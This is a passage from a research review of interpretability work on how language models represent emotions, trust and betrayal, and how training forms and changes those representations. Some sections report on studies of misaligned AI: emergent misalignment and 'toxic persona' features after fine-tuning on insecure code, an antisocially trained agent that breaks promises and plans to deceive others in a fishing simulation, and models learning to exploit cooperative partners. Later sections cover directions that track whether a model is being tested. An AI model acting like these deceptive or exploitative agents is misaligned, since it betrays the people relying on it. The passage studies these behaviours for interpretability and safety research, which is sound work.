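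Another problem is that language models may describe emotions too neatly. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) measured how well one can tell two emotions apart from ratings of the situations that cause them, such as who was responsible and how pleasant the situation was. For frustration and shame, the score was 0.59 with people's ratings and between 0.88 and 0.98 with the ratings of eight language models. People's experiences of shame and frustration evidently overlap much more than models' accounts suggest. This matters for emotion vectors because a model wrote the stories used to extract them. A clean direction for shame might reflect a stereotype of shame and work less well on what people actually write when they are ashamed. (These ratings are the models' answers, so they don't show directly how the models represent either emotion.)

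Shu and colleagues left out shame and guilt, but their results for disgust and anger show that a model can represent one emotion and still name a similar one. Disgust and anger shared more features than any other pair, and their features tended to be active on the same texts. When the researchers copied disgust features into other texts, the models often answered "anger". Amplifying the disgust features already present raised the average recognition score for disgust from about 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect. So the models had information about disgust that stronger anger features were masking. Guilt or sadness could mask shame in the same way, so a model that answers "guilt" might still represent shame. The same analysis would be possible for shame and guilt, because ISEAR, one of the collections the researchers used, includes people's own accounts of both.

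A more controlled test would keep the misdeed constant and vary two things. A nurse gives a patient the wrong dose, and either a colleague sees it or nobody does. The nurse then thinks either about the patient or about being a worthless nurse. If the model represents shame as psychologists define it, the activation along a shame direction should depend mainly on what the nurse thinks about, even when nobody saw the mistake. It should depend mainly on whether a colleague saw the mistake if the model instead represents being caught, as Peiris's argument about situations would suggest. Ablating the direction should also make the model worse at predicting that an ashamed person will hide, without much affecting its predictions about apologies.

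### Trust

Trust usually means one party trusting another to do a particular thing. A person can trust a surgeon to operate but not to keep a secret. Theories disagree about what trust consists of. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) tested which of five theories best matches the internal representations of the language model GPT-J-6B. The research group EleutherAI released GPT-J-6B in 2021, so the model is very old by current standards.

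For each concept, the researchers had GPT-4o write 100 one-line stories that show it and 100 that show its opposite, all involving two software engineers, Katherine and Alice. In the stories about willingness, for example, Alice is either willing or unwilling to help Katherine with her work. The researchers averaged GPT-J's activations over all the tokens in each story, subtracted the average for the negative stories from the average for the positive ones, and then averaged the result over all 28 layers. They then computed the cosine similarity between the vector for Katherine's trust in Alice and the vectors for the concepts in each theory. They counted a similarity above 0.6 as strong because only a fifth of the pairs in a separate set of 60 concept vectors exceeded it.

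| Theory | What trust is | Average similarity | Concepts above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | A belief that the other is competent, willing and predictable | 0.73 | 8 of 10 |
| Marsh | An estimate, updated by experience, that the other will act helpfully | 0.70 | 7 of 9 |
| McAllister | Confidence in the other's reliability, plus an emotional bond | 0.67 | 4 of 5 |
| McKnight | Early trust in someone new, supported by rules and institutions | 0.66 | 5 of 6 |
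| Mayer | Willingness to be vulnerable to the other | 0.45 | 5 of 9 |

Debnath and colleagues conclude that Castelfranchi's theory fits best because it has the highest average similarity and the most concepts above the threshold. Counting concepts favours theories with long lists, though. McKnight's theory has a slightly higher proportion above the threshold, with five out of six compared with Castelfranchi's eight out of ten. The ranking by average depends heavily on two concepts in Mayer's theory, which comes last because risk has a similarity of −0.85 with trust and benevolence has −0.14. Without these two, its average would be 0.72, almost the same as Castelfranchi's.

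The risk stories are about whether Katherine is willing to take a risk to help Alice, which most people would associate with trusting Alice. The researchers infer that GPT-J doesn't connect trust with accepting vulnerability. That would matter for betrayal, because people can only be betrayed if they have made themselves vulnerable. But this doesn't easily explain the result for benevolence. The benevolence stories contrast Alice kindly helping Katherine with Alice spitefully harming her, and cooperation, which seems very similar, scores 0.90.

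One possible cause is the length of the stories. Many transformers produce unusually large activations at the first token of a text, whatever the text is about. If a is this activation, averaging over a story of n tokens leaves a contribution of a/n. The difference between positive stories of typical length n₊ and negative stories of typical length n₋ then includes

a (1/n₊ − 1/n₋)

This term points in the same direction for every concept, or in exactly the opposite direction if the negative stories are the longer ones. With a large enough a, two concepts could have a similarity near 0.9 or −0.9 simply because of how long their stories are. I.e., the sign of the result for risk could depend on sentence length. Whether this happened in GPT-J is easy to check by leaving out the first token or matching the lengths. (The emotion vectors in Claude avoid the problem, because averaging began at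 the 50th token.)

The study includes no steering or ablation, so it doesn't show that GPT-J uses any of these vectors. It also averages over all the layers, which mixes early ones, which are close to the dictionary entries, with later ones. The separate vectors for Katherine's trust in Alice and Alice's trust in Katherine may be the most useful part of the design, although the comparison of theories uses only the first. If the two vectors were nearly identical, the method would be detecting that a story involves trust but not who trusts whom.

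### Trust as behaviour

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) studied what models do when they have to rely on someone. They further trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. Every copy's documents described the same tasks but gave users different motives. In one version, users mostly want to help others ("prosocial"), and in another, they mostly want to exploit others ("antisocial").

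The models then played a trust game, in which a model has $10 and can send some of it to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player decides how much to return. The antisocial models generally sent less to people than the prosocial models did. When a record of ten exchanges showed that the other player had returned little, the antisocial models sent $0.08 if that player was a person and $7.19 if it was a random device. The prosocial models sent about $4.3 to the person and $5.4 to the device.

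This comparison is a good way to tell distrust of people from general caution with money, because a model that had only become more cautious would have withheld money from the device too. People also tend to demand better odds when another person decides the outcome than when chance does, which economists call betrayal aversion. The result is less clear in a second model, OLMo 3.1 32B. Its antisocial version also sent more to the device ($3.5) than to the person ($1.5), but its prosocial version sent the device $6.5, so some of the antisocial version's caution may not be about people.

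The distrust does not seem to come from something like a bad mood. Kumar and colleagues measured how far apart the prosocial and antisocial models were along a direction that combines several negative emotions. If this distance caused the difference in trust, moving a model by the same distance should remove most of the difference, but shifts of up to four times the distance changed the amount sent by at most $0.13. Larger effects required steering the model well beyond the difference that training had produced.

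A second control supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained other models on emotional accounts of good and bad luck for which nobody was to blame. In free-text descriptions of users, these models portrayed the user as manipulative 4 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the antisocial models. Training on accounts of misfortune doesn't seem to be enough to make a model distrustful.

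The change may be closer to a change in beliefs. The researchers tested claims about AI users using a direction that separates true from false statements about cities and Spanish translations. In each model, claims from its own training documents scored as more true than the competing ones. This fits Castelfranchi's view of trust as beliefs about another person better than a view of trust as a feeling. It also suggests that an experimenter who looks only for a "trust" direction could miss much of what makes a model trust someone.

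Predicted repayment doesn't fully explain how much the models sent, however. When the other player was an AI user who had returned money generously ten times, the prosocial models sent about $8.60 and the antisocial models $3.70, though both predicted they would get back around $15 if they sent the full $10. In OLMo, the antisocial models predicted slightly more repayment from a stranger than the prosocial ones did, but still sent less. Predicted repayment and willingness to rely on someone seem to be partly separate, so researchers should look for representations of each.

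The antisocial models also attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other models. For requests that could serve good or bad purposes, seeing that a user had made exploitative requests before raised the other models' suspicion by 26 to 29 points. The antisocial models' suspicion did not rise, but they already suspected 99 per cent of these requests without any history, so the result doesn't show whether they can learn from a user's history. A fairer test would use requests that they suspect closer to half the time without any history.

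A result from Claude hints, less strongly, that trust isn't simply pleasantness. "Be trusted with something important to someone" came third among the 64 activities in the preference experiment, but its description activated the "blissful" vector less (0.009) than "work on something you find genuinely boring" did (0.023).

### Betrayal

When Marta's brother empties her tin, he betrays her, because she had told him about it and relied on him to leave it alone. A stranger who emptied it would be stealing from her, but not betraying her. So a representation of betrayal has to combine an earlier relationship with a later act and specify who betrayed whom.

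Direct evidence about betrayal inside models is very thin. Glover used one passage for each of eight emotions, with betrayal among them, to find emotional features in Gemma 3 1B. In the 310 features that were active only for emotional passages, betrayal was the most isolated of the eight. It was least similar to love, with a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with an average of 0.88 across all pairs. That is a small difference, and a single passage about betrayal differs from a single passage about love in many ways besides the emotion. It also depends on the analysis. In the vectors that Glover built from the most distinctive features for use in steering, love was the isolated emotion instead. (Glover's summary of the Anthropic study places anger near betrayal, but betrayal isn't among its 171 emotions.)

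The method used on Claude would have hidden betrayal. The 100 story topics include a roommate who reads a student's journal, a friend who lies about their job, and two strangers who discover that they are dating the same person. But subtracting the grand mean removes the topics, including the betrayal in them. Even the stories for "inspired" include one in which two women who have been seeing the same man plan a mentoring programme together. The same stories could instead be used to find a direction for the situation of betrayal. Averaging the 2,052 stories on each topic across all the emotions would remove most of the feelings, and the topics that involve betrayal could then be compared with the innocent ones.

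Feelings alone are a poor substitute for betrayal itself, because the related emotions fall into different clusters. "Hurt" and "heartbroken" are in the cluster with shame, "resentful" and "insulted" are in the one with anger, and "vengeful" and "vindictive" are in a small group with "proud". Two messages to Claude also describe betrayals that have no single emotion in common. One, about a best friend of twenty years whose life story was invented, was meant to test surprise. The other, about a coworker who took credit for the user's work, was meant to test anger.

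### Who betrayed whom

Even a perfect betrayal direction would give the same reading for "The brother betrayed Marta" and "Marta betrayed her brother", since both sentences are about betrayal. Adding information about the two people doesn't help by itself. Let b stand for betrayal, and let x and y stand for the brother and Marta. Then

b + x + y = b + y + x

so the sum is the same in both cases. To keep the roles apart, the model must treat the two people differently. It could, for example, transform the betrayer's vector with one matrix, A, and the victim's with another, P:

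b + A x + P y for the brother betraying Marta

b + A y + P x for Marta betraying her brother

These are generally different, so a later layer can recover who did what. Attention heads could do this, because each applies its own matrices to what it copies. A model could also store the roles separately, with "betrayer" at the tokens for the brother and "betrayed" at the tokens for Marta.

Interpretability researchers call this the binding problem, and the results on Claude include signs of both solutions. The model could retrieve the right person's emotion at a word such as "her", so it had stored which emotion belonged to whom. It also had two sets of emotion directions, one for the present speaker and one for the other, as we would expect if it applied two different transformations to the same content. But these speaker roles belong to a conversation, and neither sibling is speaking in Marta's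 story. To show binding for betrayal, researchers would need to swap whatever marks the two people's roles, leave the rest of the activations unchanged, and find that the model now predicts that the brother is the furious one.

### More direct tests

An experimenter could look for betrayal among the features of an existing SAE, or build a direction from the noun. To build the direction, they record the activation for "betrayal" in a neutral sentence, subtract the average for many other nouns, and add the result while the model is writing about something else. If the model begins to write about treachery, the direction carries the meaning of the word. This addition test would be fairly easy to pass, because a vector made from a word may do little more than make that word and its associates more likely. Hu and colleagues also found that the activations of abstract words vary especially widely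 with the prompt. An SAE feature labelled "betrayal" could likewise activate on "traitor" and "backstabbing" but not when Marta finds the tin empty.

The simulations by Kumar and colleagues are better material because the betrayals happen over time. Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then discuss them, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. Catches of ten tons each would keep the lake full. None of the 15 groups that included an antisocial model sustained the stock for twelve months. After promising to limit its catch, that agent broke the promise in 82 per cent of the following months. In one run, an agent called Luke took 30 tons, agreed to a limit of 10, and then planned to take 12 because it expected to persuade the others that the excess was a mistake. When challenged, it apologised and then exceeded the limit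 again.

Here the other four agents rely on Luke's promise and then learn that he broke it. If they have a structure for betrayal, it should become more active when they learn of Luke's second catch than when they learn of an equal catch by someone who made no promise.

Ordinary stories allow a similar comparison. Let m(trust, theft) be the average activation for stories in which Marta confides in her brother and he takes the money. Let the other three averages cover stories in which she doesn't confide in him, he doesn't take it, or both. Then compute

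v = [m(trust, theft) − m(trust, no theft)] − [m(no trust, theft) − m(no trust, no theft)]

The first bracket is the difference theft makes when there was trust, and the second is the difference it makes when there wasn't. If the model only adds a representation of theft to a representation of trust, the two brackets are equal and v is zero. A consistent nonzero v across stories about tins, city gates and business accounts would mean that the model represents the combination of trust and theft as more than the sum of the two. Swapping who confided in whom, while keeping the same words in each story, would test whether the model also represents each person's role correctly.

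## How does training form these structures, and does later training change them?

Running a finished model on stories of betrayal leaves its weights unchanged, but during training every passage changes them slightly. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage known as pretraining. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the model's loss is

loss = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

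where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. After each batch of text, training moves every weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w → w − η ∂loss/∂w

where η sets the size of the step.

Suppose Marta finds the tin empty and rings her brother, and a partly trained model gives the word "rang" a probability of 0.05. If information about the betrayal raises this to 0.20, the loss at that token falls by log 4, or about 1.4, so training favours weights that supply the information. Sofroniew and colleagues make the same argument about emotions. A frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents the frustration can better predict the customer's next message.

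This explains why a model should learn something about betrayal, but not why it should use a single structure for every kind. It may do so because more passages strengthen a shared structure than a narrow one. Suppose the training text contains 40 kinds of betrayal, with 100 passages about each. A structure that helps only with stolen savings lowers the loss on 100 passages, while one that helps with every betrayal lowers it on all 4,000, so training strengthens it many more times. If all 4,000 passages were about stolen savings, the two would do equally well, and training would not favor the general one. This is a simplification, because passages can push a shared structure in conflicting directions and a large model has room for many narrow structures. But it suggests that the variety of betrayals in the training text could matter as much as their number.

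### How often must terms occur together?

The best evidence on number comes from factual knowledge. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied about two dozen relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. They tested whether one linear formula could stand in for the model's own computation across a whole relation:

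o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the activation at the subject ("France") in a middle layer, and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples per relation by measuring how small changes in s affect o.

The researchers tested the formula by using it to edit the activation for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer. For example, an edit should make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. A relation's causality score is the share of these edits that work, and the researchers treated relations scoring above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

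They then counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same stretch of training text, searching about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms. In the OLMo models, whose developers publish both the training data and intermediate versions, these counts correlated with causality at 0.82. Counts of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59) were less closely related to it. Above a certain average count per pair, relations reliably had a linear structure:

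| Model | Average count needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J 6B | About 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | About 4,000 |

The two larger models needed less exposure, though three models are too few to establish a trend. In OLMo, the threshold was the same at all eight training stages tested, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Relations that were common enough already had their linear structure at 41 billion tokens. The number of exposures therefore seems to matter more than how long the model has been training.

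Models can also answer factual questions correctly without such a structure. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, and the causality score for that relation was 44 per cent, yet OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time when given five examples. Similarly, a model that continues betrayal stories well might be relying on many narrow regularities, so good continuations are weak evidence for an engram.

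Merullo and colleagues did not show that a model needs 1,000 examples of betrayal to form a representation of it. They left non-factual relations for later work, and no two terms reliably indicate a betrayal whenever they appear together. They also observed frequency without manipulating it. Common pairs probably occur in more varied contexts, so part of the apparent effect of frequency could be an effect of variety.

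### Many repetitions or many situations?

No published study appears to have tested whether more varied examples help a model form a general representation of betrayal or any similar concept. An experimenter could train two small models from scratch on the same general text, adding 4,000 betrayal stories to each. One model's stories would all be about stolen savings, while the other's would cover 40 kinds of betrayal, and both sets would use the word "betrayal" equally often. The experimenter would then test both models on a kind of betrayal absent from their training data, such as a general opening the city gates to the enemy. If variety matters, a betrayal direction found in the second model should detect the new case better than one found in the first, and ablating it should worsen the model's predictions about that case more.

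The nearest evidence comes from further training of a finished assistant. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained Qwen 2.5 14B on bad advice and measured how badly it behaved on unrelated questions. With the number of bad examples fixed, spreading them over four subjects instead of one caused more bad behaviour. The whole increase could not be explained by the model adding up four separate lessons, or by it responding to any mixture of subjects. This supports the idea that variety encourages general learning. However, this model probably already had the general structure, so the result is about using such a structure rather than forming one.

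### When do features appear?

An ordinary SAE describes a model at one moment. Researchers who train a separate SAE on each saved version of a model, called a checkpoint, can't easily match the features in one list to those in another. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one list for all the checkpoints:

z = σ(Σ_t W_enc,t h_t + b_enc)

ĥ_t = W_dec,t z + b_dec,t

Here h_t is the activation that checkpoint t computes for a given token. All checkpoints share the same feature strengths z, but each has its own decoder and therefore its own direction for each feature. If a direction's length is close to zero, the checkpoint lacks that feature.

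Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. The features' directions before that step were nearly at right angles to their directions after it, and from then on they rotated slowly.

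Most features that formed during training were present in more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints. Eleven of those checkpoints come from before step 1,000, so a feature that formed at that step and never disappeared would be present in the other 21, or 66 per cent. Most features therefore lasted for nearly all the rest of training. A feature can evidently keep responding to the same texts while its direction drifts, and an engram for betrayal might do the same. A betrayal direction taken from one checkpoint would then detect the engram less and less accurately in later checkpoints, even if the engram were still intact.

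Bayazit and two colleagues followed the learning of grammar in three models with about a billion parameters each. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), they estimated how much each feature helped the model choose the right verb form at each checkpoint, and then compared the checkpoints:

share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / Σ |effect at each checkpoint|

Early features in Pythia responded to pieces of words, such as the end of "vans". A feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", had most of its effect at 4 billion tokens of training. A feature for nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions", had no effect at 1 billion tokens and 82 per cent of its effect at the end of training. "Betrayal" is also a noun made from a verb, but a model can detect that grammatical form without representing what a betrayal is.

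| What the model acquires | When | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Most lasting features begin to form | Around step 1,000 of 143,000 | Pythia 160M and 6.9B |
| Features that respond to the previous token | Steps 1,000 to 5,000 | Pythia 6.9B |
| Features that depend on wider context or on repeated sequences | Mostly steps 10,000 to 100,000 | Pythia 6.9B |
| Above 90 per cent accuracy on matching verbs to subjects | Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens | Pythia 1B |

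More complex features tend to reach peak strength later in training, but the link is weak. When Ge and colleagues had a model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, the correlation between rating and time of peak strength was only 0.31. A structure for betrayal would presumably form late, since betrayal depends on who relied on whom, but this correlation gives that only limited support.

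Later features may also depend on early ones. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) identified about 50 features in two small Pythia models that were largely fixed within the first 1 per cent of training. Ablating these together did much more damage than ablating the same number of other features. By the end of training, 64 per cent of all active features had become attached to these early features. A concept of betrayal might build on earlier features for people, promises and harm.

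None of these studies looked for representations of trust, danger, shame or betrayal. The Pythia checkpoints are public, so researchers could extract a betrayal direction from each one and find the earliest checkpoint where that direction distinguishes the two versions of Marta's story that contain the same words.

### From base model to assistant

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the finished one to see whether post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, changes its emotion representations. They gave both versions neutral questions and emotionally challenging prompts, and measured the emotion vectors just before the reply. The measurements from the two versions correlated at 0.83 on the neutral questions and 0.67 on the challenging prompts.

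The changes were much the same for both sets of prompts (r = 0.90), which suggests a general shift in tone. The finished model had higher readings for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lower ones for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". For example, when one user tells the model that it is "basically perfect", the base model replies as if flattered, whereas the finished model replies that such praise makes it a bit uncomfortable. The differences were larger in later layers, as we would expect if post-training mainly affects the reply the model is about to give.

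This comparison relies on Sofroniew and colleagues' stated assumption that the vectors they used for both versions kept their meaning. If the base model's own direction for fear had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction used to measure it, an equally strong fear representation would give a reading 20 per cent lower in the base model. The researchers would then mistakenly find that fear had increased during post-training. The high correlations make a complete rearrangement unlikely, but they don't rule out moderate changes of this kind.

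Hollowell found a similar map of emotions in Gemma, a base model, which shows that pretraining is enough to produce one. But Gemma and Claude are different models, so the result can't show how far later training moved any direction in Claude.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* extracted vectors for 21 emotions from both the base and assistant versions of six small models. In five of the six, the arrangement of the emotion vectors hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.92 between the two versions. The 21 emotions include "guilty" and "afraid", but nothing for trust or betrayal.

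Even this doesn't show that the directions stayed in place. The study compared the similarities between emotions, which would be identical if post-training had rotated all 21 vectors together. It didn't measure the cosine similarity between the base and assistant versions of each vector. That would be easy to do in an open model, since post-training starts from the base model's weights and the two versions share an activation space.

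The exception was Gemma 3 1B, where the arrangement changed considerably. The study concludes that post-training reorganises only representations that are still immature. That conclusion seems premature because it depends on one model, whose activations in the base version all pointed in nearly the same direction. The study warns that its comparisons become unreliable in such cases.

### New rewards and old structures

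Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tested what reward does when the task has no emotional content. They trained several models to move through a maze of emoji, such as a ruler and a card index, rewarding them for reaching one emoji and punishing them for reaching another. They then extracted one vector from the paths that led to reward and another from those that led to punishment.

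The punishment vector made words about failure and impossibility more likely, and it aligned with negative emotions. Steering with it made the models describe themselves negatively, refuse more requests and go back over their work excessively. The reward vector pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction and had the opposite effects. Swapping the rewarded and punished emoji didn't change these results, so associations with rulers can't explain them.

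The same vectors also worked in models that had never seen the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that training made use of an existing representation of how well things are going for the model, relative to its goals. Hollowell reports from their work that this axis closely matches the valence axis of the emotion vectors (R² = 0.948) and is partially present in models that have had only pretraining. Post-training may therefore have strengthened it.

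This resembles a mouse learning to freeze at a tone, since the mouse could already fear things and training connects that fear to a new cue. The effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with ordinary training on examples, so this kind of reuse doesn't require reward. But the reused structure only distinguishes good from bad, the coarsest part of the emotion map, and a model could easily reuse it without having a structure for betrayal.

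General-purpose directions may not all come from pretraining. *The Value Axis* (2026) found a direction for a model's expectation of doing well at its current task, which works across mathematics, coding and other areas. The study did not test whether the direction comes from pretraining or post-training.

### A character that narrow training brings back

A more specific example of reuse comes from fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of examples of insecure code. The model then recommended crimes and praised dictators in reply to questions unrelated to code. This effect, which they named emergent misalignment, was much less common when the training presented the same code as material for a security course.

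Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment by comparing feature strengths before and after fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained an SAE on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and narrowed its 2.1 million features to the ten that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The strongest was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and steering away from it suppressed the misbehaviour in fine-tuned models.

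The change probably spreads because a model can lower its loss on bad advice by strengthening a character it already represents, and that character affects answers on every subject. Such a feature can become more active well before misaligned behaviour appears. It did so when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the model still scored zero for misaligned behaviour. That behaviour appeared at 25 per cent with health advice and at 75 per cent with code.

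In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. Among a million web documents, those that most activated the important features included many stories about villains and domination.

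However, fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, while fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had generated from the same content did. Training on text about villains is apparently not enough to make the assistant act like one, and the form or artificial wording of the examples matters too. The search is also limited evidence about a feature's origins, because the documents that activate the feature now may not be the ones that created it.

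Nadaf tested whether such a structure plays a causal role during training. He had Qwen 2.5 14B process identical responses with the speaker described as either reckless or cautious, and used the differences in activation to find a small set of persona directions. The sets from four unrelated topics overlapped 657 times as much as random ones. Removing the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

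This result seems to pass both the removal and addition tests, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the examples, so some of the protection may come from blocking learning altogether. The persona directions existed before the fine-tuning, but they may not have formed during pretraining, because the model had already been through post-training.

Fine-tuning may damage the characters a model can play as well as select among them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the characters become less rich and less distinct, and tests this by having models answer questionnaires as various people before and after fine-tuning. If the proposal is right, later training can change the structures it reuses.

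The closest example to betrayal is an experiment with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can profit by exploiting the other's cooperation. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings against a cooperative partner, and it learned to exploit the partner. It also became more selfish in other tasks, such as deciding how much money to share. They measured only behaviour, so the cause could be a structure for exploiting trust, a general selfish persona or something else. Checking whether the training changed the model's internal response to stories like Marta's would help to distinguish these explanations.

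### Removed or only hidden?

If later training makes a model stop using a concept, the concept may still be in the weights. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century psychologist, found a way to detect such hidden memories in people. Someone who can no longer recite a list may still relearn it faster than they first learned it. The saving is

saving = 1 − (effort to relearn) / (effort to learn)

A person who needed ten readings at first and four later has a saving of 0.6, so they had retained something even though they could recall nothing.

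Emergent misalignment provides a similar test of whether the helpful assistant survives fine-tuning that seems to replace it. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples removed almost all the misaligned answers. Good health advice worked nearly as well, although it is unrelated to code. Recovery from so little data suggests that the assistant's earlier behaviour was still available. Measuring how much the earlier training sped up recovery would also require comparing the model with one that had never learned that behaviour.

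Retraining on health advice weakened the broad persona but left some of the narrow habit of writing insecure code. The model retrained this way was still more likely to write such code than the one retrained on secure code.

Vetter and colleagues restored good behaviour without any retraining. In their misaligned version of Gemma 2 9B, steering away from one feature lowered the rate of misaligned answers to about 1 per cent. In other cases, it worked to strengthen features that fine-tuning had suppressed, such as those for being an assistant. The weights stayed the same, so they must still have contained what the model needed to behave well. (Not every feature worked in this way. Some that could produce misalignment in a normal model failed to reverse it in a fine-tuned one.)

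Removing the bad persona is harder than restoring the good one. Nadaf edited the weights of a misaligned model in three ways, and none removed its disposition to misbehave. After the most precise edit, adding the persona directions still produced misaligned answers at the same strength as before. About 97 per cent of the activity carrying the disposition had re-formed in the directions the edit had cleared.

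This is less surprising given that every layer adds to the residual stream. An edit that stops some layers from writing along a direction leaves the other layers' contributions in place, and later layers may be able to recompute the information from what remains. An engram for betrayal spread over many layers would be similarly hard to delete. Nadaf's result comes from one model and one disposition, though, so it doesn't show that deletion is impossible.

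Developers also use "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose particular knowledge. If such a method targeted betrayal, the model's refusal to define the word would be weak evidence that the method had worked, because the model might still predict that Marta will ring her brother in a fury. A better test would retrain the model on a few stories about stolen savings and then give it the story of the general at the city gates. If it immediately handled that story well, the old structure had probably only been hidden, but if it improved only on stories about stolen savings, the structure shared by different kinds of betrayal may be gone.

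## Do they survive changes of wording, format and language?

A direction extracted from short stories may partly reflect the short-story format. If Marta's story is written as a police report, the direction could then fail to detect the betrayal, even if the model recognises it.

### Being tested, in 36 framings

Noël measured this problem for directions that supposedly represent whether a model is being tested. These directions come from comparing prompts that announce a test with prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six prompts of each kind and paired them in every possible way, which gave 36 directions. In one of the test announcements, human overseers are watching a supervised trial for misconduct. The descriptions of ordinary use include a private chat, a service that answers requests from an app, and an agent halfway through a job for a user. The task that followed was the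 same, character for character, in every prompt, so only the framing could make the directions differ.

In ten models from four families, two directions built from the same pair of framings but different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Two directions built from different pairs of framings had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Unrelated directions in such a large space would be close to 90 degrees apart, so these directions have something in common. But testing reliability only by splitting the tasks would make a direction look almost perfectly stable, even though it changes considerably with the framings.

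A single task already recovered a framing's direction at 0.99, so more tasks wouldn't help. When Noël used only the last token of each prompt, the similarity across framings was 0.35, so including the framing's words in the average doesn't explain the disagreement.

Each direction is a difference between two averages, so it splits into three parts:

d_ij = c + a_i − b_j

Noël attributes 27.3 per cent of the variance to the term common to all framings (c), 39.9 per cent to the terms for each announcement (a_i) and 31.5 per cent to the terms for each description (b_j).

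These shares explain the average of 0.37. Each direction is compared with 35 others. Five of them use the same announcement and should agree with it at about 0.67 (0.273 + 0.399), and five use the same description of ordinary use and should agree at about 0.59. The other 25 share neither and should agree at only 0.27. The average over all 35 is 0.375, almost exactly what Noël measured. Two research groups that each wrote their own prompts would share no framing, so 0.27 is the more realistic figure for them.

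This much variation can reverse a conclusion. In four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, 21 of the 36 directions suggested that the internal signal of being tested is stronger in larger models, and 15 suggested it is weaker. The correlations with model size ran from −0.99 to +0.94. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign of this correlation, and both results fall within this range.

Noël presents this as a finding about the measuring method, not about whether models represent being tested. The evidence about directions comes from only one concept (a second, refusal, appears only in a check on the scores), and the ten models have at most 7 billion parameters. The framings also differ in meaning as well as wording. The announcements include a leaderboard and a red-team exercise, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and a good model should represent the difference between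 these. So the 27 per cent probably understates how much of a direction would survive simple rewording. It is more comparable to the part of a betrayal direction that would remain if betraying a friend, an employer and a country were each compared with a different kind of loyalty.

### Averaging over many framings

If the parts specific to each framing point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel in an average, while the common part stays. Suppose two researchers each average over their own k announcements and k descriptions, and that new framings vary as much as Noël's do. The specific parts then shrink in proportion to k, and the two averaged directions should have a cosine similarity of about

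0.273 / (0.273 + 0.714/k)

where 0.714 is the sum of the two framing-specific shares.

| Framings on each side (k) | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

Noël makes a similar calculation for the scores researchers use to compare models. With one framing, the reliability of such a comparison was 0.018, far below the conventional standard of 0.8. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541, which is still below 0.8 because the four models hardly differ. If models differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine framings would be enough to reach 0.8.

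However, averaging preserves whatever the framings have in common, which may include more than the concept. This could also affect the emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues, whose stories cover 100 topics. But while Noël's prompts convey the concept through a fixed framing followed by a task, each emotion story conveys the emotion through a new plot. The stories therefore vary how the concept is conveyed, which is what most needs varying, far more than a handful of framings would. The vectors are also most active in the parts of a story that express the emotion or let the reader infer it, which would be surprising if they mainly reflected the genre.

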